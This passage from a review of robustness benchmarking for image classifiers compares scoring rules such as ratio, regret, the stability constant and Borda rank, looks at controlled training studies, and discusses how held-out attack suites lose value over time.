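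The minimum ratio can also come from an attack that hardly matters. If a specialist gets 20% on a very strong attack and a defence gets 0.6%, the ratio is 3% and the regret is 19.4 points. On a milder attack where the specialist gets 80% and the defence 40%, the ratio is 50% but the regret is 40 points. The first attack has the lower ratio, but a developer deciding what to fix would usually care more about the second, because matching the specialist there would fix errors on about twice as many images.

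Spatial attacks were the hardest overall. The best ratio any defence achieved across attack strengths was 38.5 against Elastic and 50.4 against StAdv. None of the top three defences in the average ranking achieved either score.

Dai and colleagues also varied one factor at a time in networks they trained themselves. With perceptual training:

- ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 had higher ratios and higher clean accuracy than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.
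- Adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio but left the worst-case ratio about the same. Accuracy under StAdv and recolouring fell relative to the specialists.
- Longer training raised the average ratio and lowered the worst-case one, mainly because of Elastic.

One of these networks, a ResNet-18 with synthetic data, reached an average ratio of 69.1. The paper calls this the best result so far, but also says that these experiments used weaker Lp attacks and that the scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

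A second score, the stability constant, shows how a measure can break down when defences have different knowledge. It compares a known attack A₁ with any attack A₂ of similar difficulty, and takes the largest value of

| Acc(A₁) − Acc(A₂) | / | s(A₁) − s(A₂) |

where s is the specialist's error. A small value is meant to show that robustness declines smoothly. The defence with no training attacks scores 1.75, while the others on the leaderboard score between 458 and 5,823. Its only "known attack" is the unaltered image, so it has far fewer pairs on which to do badly. Dai and colleagues accordingly advise comparing this score only between networks trained on the same attacks.

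The benchmark excludes any network with random outputs or an optimisation loop, because its standard attacks may not work properly on such networks. This rules out diffusion purifiers and makes it easier to justify treating the remaining entries equally.

### A controlled study of architecture, pretraining and training method

MultiRobustBench ranks networks that other researchers had already trained. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* instead trained its own 1,440 networks, starting from 40 pretrained backbones and using the same ten-step L∞ attack at 4/255 and the same augmentations for all of them.

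One of its two losses was ordinary adversarial training. The other, TRADES, trains on the clean image and adds a penalty when the network's predictions change under attack:

L = CE( f(x), y ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

CE is the usual classification loss, KL measures how much the two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and x′ is the attacked image. The researchers fixed β at 1 because ordinary adversarial training has no equivalent setting to tune. TRADES's overall lead therefore applies only to β = 1, and tuning β might increase it.

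Each configuration also got the same 140 minutes of computing time for tuning. If one trial took 7 minutes for a small network and 35 for a large one, the small network would get 20 trials and the large one 4. An equal number of trials would have given the large network five times as much computation. Comparing at equal time is useful to a developer with a fixed budget, but comparing at equal trials would come closer to measuring what each architecture can do. The tuning minimised the training loss on validation images and did not use the unseen perturbations.

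The ranking depended heavily on the length of fine-tuning. The table shows this for two configurations, both trained with TRADES. Mean accuracy is over all six datasets and five test conditions. Configurations are ranked out of 80 by Borda score, which gives a configuration points for each rival it beats on each combination of dataset and condition.

| Backbone | 50 epochs: mean accuracy, Borda rank | 5 epochs: mean accuracy, Borda rank |
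|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base, ordinary pretraining | 66.0%, 1st | 19.3%, 57th |
| ConvNeXt-tiny, adversarial pretraining | 49.0%, 26th | 20.2%, 1st |

The second backbone would have won a comparison limited to five epochs, while the first would have won by a wide margin after fifty. However, ConvNeXt-base's fall from 1st to 57th is partly due to the Borda score. By mean accuracy, it still ranks 6th after five epochs, about one point behind ConvNeXt-tiny. It did well on a few combinations and badly on many, which lowers its Borda rank more than its rank by mean accuracy.

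Adversarial pretraining also gives a model prior knowledge of attacks. After five epochs of fine-tuning, the top four configurations by Borda score all had adversarially pretrained backbones. After fifty, the best of these ranked ninth. A five-epoch comparison with an ordinary backbone would therefore favour the adversarially pretrained one, even though both see the same attack during fine-tuning.

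In the later study, larger backbones did consistently better after fifty epochs, whereas MultiRobustBench found an advantage for smaller ResNets. Most of the later study's backbones were pretrained on large image collections before fine-tuning, while MultiRobustBench used models trained on CIFAR-10. Pretraining may give large networks the features they need to avoid overfitting to one attack, though neither study tested this. Testers can't correct for size with a general rule, so they have to compare defences on models of the same size.

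The paper describes its five test conditions as unseen during training, but only L1 changes, L2 changes and common corruptions are new. The other two are no perturbation and L∞ changes at the same limit of 4/255 used in training. Even among the corruptions, brightness and contrast resemble the colour changes in the training augmentations.

The adversarial tests are probably too easy as well. For each norm, the researchers rotated four AutoAttack methods over the test images, so they apparently used only one method on each image. If the four methods fooled a network on 40%, 30%, 30% and 20% of images, the rotation would give an error of about 30%. Running all four on every image and keeping the worst result would give at least 40%.

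These problems matter less for comparing backbones, since the study used the same test for all the networks. They would matter more for comparing P with K. The study doesn't attempt that comparison, since none of its networks were trained on the L1 changes, L2 changes or corruptions in the test. But it does show how much architecture, pretraining and training time can change a score when the training attack stays the same. A difference in any of these could hide the effect of designing a defence for a known attack, or be mistaken for it.

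### Whether the two kinds should share a ranking

Some researchers hold that methods that rely on different knowledge solve different problems. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) applies this view to attacks that copy a model by querying it. It groups the attacks by what the attacker knows and treats those in the same group as comparable, because different assumptions make the task easier or harder. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* likewise argues that defences described without a threat model can't be meaningfully compared, because their developers may have assumed different attackers when testing them.

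On this view, ranking P against K is like ranking two students when one has already seen a quarter of the exam. K's 48% on Elastic shows what adversarial training can do against a known attack, while P's 30% shows how far L∞ training carries over to it. Averaging each score with that model's other scores therefore gives two averages that don't measure the same thing.

The argument against separate rankings is that a company deploying an image classifier has to choose one, and its users don't care how the network came to resist warping. If K's developers expected warping and trained for it, that is a reason to buy K. Separate rankings would leave the company with two winners and no way to choose between them.

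Both arguments are right, but about different decisions. Knowing the perturbations in advance is an unfair advantage when testing whether a method generalises, but a legitimate one when choosing what to deploy. Even then, K's result on Elastic is good evidence about Elastic and poor evidence about a new kind of attack, so the buyer needs separate results for known and held-out perturbations as well as the total.

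| Decision | What to compare | Score to use |
|---|---|---|
| Which training method generalises better | Defences with the same knowledge, on attacks that none of them used | Mean accuracy at equal clean accuracy |
| Whether to collect examples of a perturbation | The same network trained with and without them | Gain on that perturbation, and any loss on others |
| What to deploy against chance perturbations | All candidates, as they would be shipped | Mean accuracy weighted by expected frequency |
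| What to deploy against an attacker who can choose | All candidates, under adaptive attacks | Union accuracy |
| What to deploy when nobody knows the frequencies | All candidates, with specialists | Maximum regret |

The first row favours P, but only because of Snow. K is ahead on L2, and results on two attacks are weak evidence about a third. If P and K differ only in the extra training, the second row shows that this training adds 18 points on Elastic and loses 16 on Snow. The result in the third row depends on whether warps make up more than 28% of the mixture described earlier. The fourth row requires results for each image, and the fifth favours P.

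A buyer may also have minimum accuracy requirements, and an average can't show whether a defence meets them. The framework behind MultiRobustBench allows a separate threshold for each attack. Only P qualifies if the buyer requires at least 25% accuracy under every attack, while only K qualifies if the requirement is 45% under Elastic.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* also recommends that papers on new defences report results for several threat models instead of one implied baseline. This would suit both readers who want to compare defences within one threat model and readers who need to weigh all the threat models for a deployment.

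A third position is that the comparison should continue after an attack becomes known. In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues argue that a defence should come with a quick way of adapting to new attacks. They set out a test with three numbers: the error allowed just after someone discovers an attack, a lower error allowed later, and the grace period between them. Both limits apply to the worst result for each image across all attacks known so far.

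The CIFAR-10 results from their 2025 paper can illustrate the test. Suppose a company allows an error of 70% on the day warping becomes known and 46% from the next day.

- The L2-trained network without the penalty fails at once. Its accuracy under warping is 2.1%, so its error is at least 97.9%. The best of three ways of fine-tuning it reduces the error on L2 and warping together to 48.7%, which is still too high.
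- The network with the penalty starts with an error of at most 68.7%. About four hours of fine-tuning on warping reduce this to 45.0%, so it passes both parts.

The test treats a partial-knowledge defence and a known-model defence as two stages of the same system. The company can use held-out accuracy to predict how badly the system will perform on the first day, and accuracy after fine-tuning to predict how it will perform from then on. The test still needs further held-out attacks, because fine-tuning on one attack can lower accuracy on another. Fine-tuning the second network on warping lowered its accuracy under L∞ changes from 34.0% to 21.4%.

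### How a held-out suite ages

Kang and colleagues published code for their six test attacks, so they had to ask others not to train on the attacks. Every published suite relies on similar restraint, and it becomes a weaker test over time even if nobody trains on it.

Researchers may have good reasons to train on the attacks. Dai and colleagues used all eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA in their 2025 experiments to study adaptation. They fine-tuned networks on 144 pairs of an initial attack and a new one, and reported which penalties helped. They weren't entering those networks in the benchmark, but a developer who later adopts the penalty that worked best has benefited from the core attacks without running any of them.

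Publication also favours defences that scored well by luck. Suppose twenty teams develop equally good defences, and each defence's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the twenty scores will, on average, be about 1.9 points above that defence's true level. If journals and leaderboards highlight that defence, later teams will copy its design and compare their own work with an inflated score.

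Attacks can also overfit to the defences they are tested on. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a standard leaderboard for adversarial robustness, observed that researchers kept testing new L∞ attacks on the same few public models, and that some attacks might already have overfitted to them. An attack refined on an old model may be weaker against a new one, which would make the new defence look more robust than it is.

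*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers test defences against backdoors, recommends prioritising diverse categories of attack, including both established and recent ones, over the number of attacks. It warns that relying on a few usual datasets, models and attacks can produce defences overfitted to them.

A simple check is whether an attack was invented after the defence was finished, since it then can't have influenced the defence. The Wood attack from 2023 is held out for the perceptually trained networks that Laidlaw and colleagues released in 2020. For a defence built in 2026, the same attack is held out only if the developers avoided both the attack and everything tuned on it. Each paper should give the date its defence was finished, and each benchmark should show which attacks came later. A later attack can still fall within the range of perturbations the defence was trained on, so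 evaluators should also measure how similar the attack is to those perturbations.

Benchmark organisers can also keep some attacks secret until all the defences have been submitted. They would have to run the tests themselves and try hard enough to break each defence that a failed attack is evidence of robustness. Each score they return reveals a little about the secret attacks, so they should limit the number of submissions. Once the results are published, the attacks can become development attacks for the next round, much as Kaufmann and colleagues moved Fog out of the test when they rewrote the 2019 benchmark.

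Scores on a new attack suite cannot be compared with scores on an old one unless some defences are evaluated on both. Suppose a frozen network scores 40% on the old suite and 30% on the new one, and a new defence scores 38% on the new suite. The new defence seems 2 points worse if its score is compared with the network's published score on the old suite, but it is 8 points better when both are tested on the new suite.
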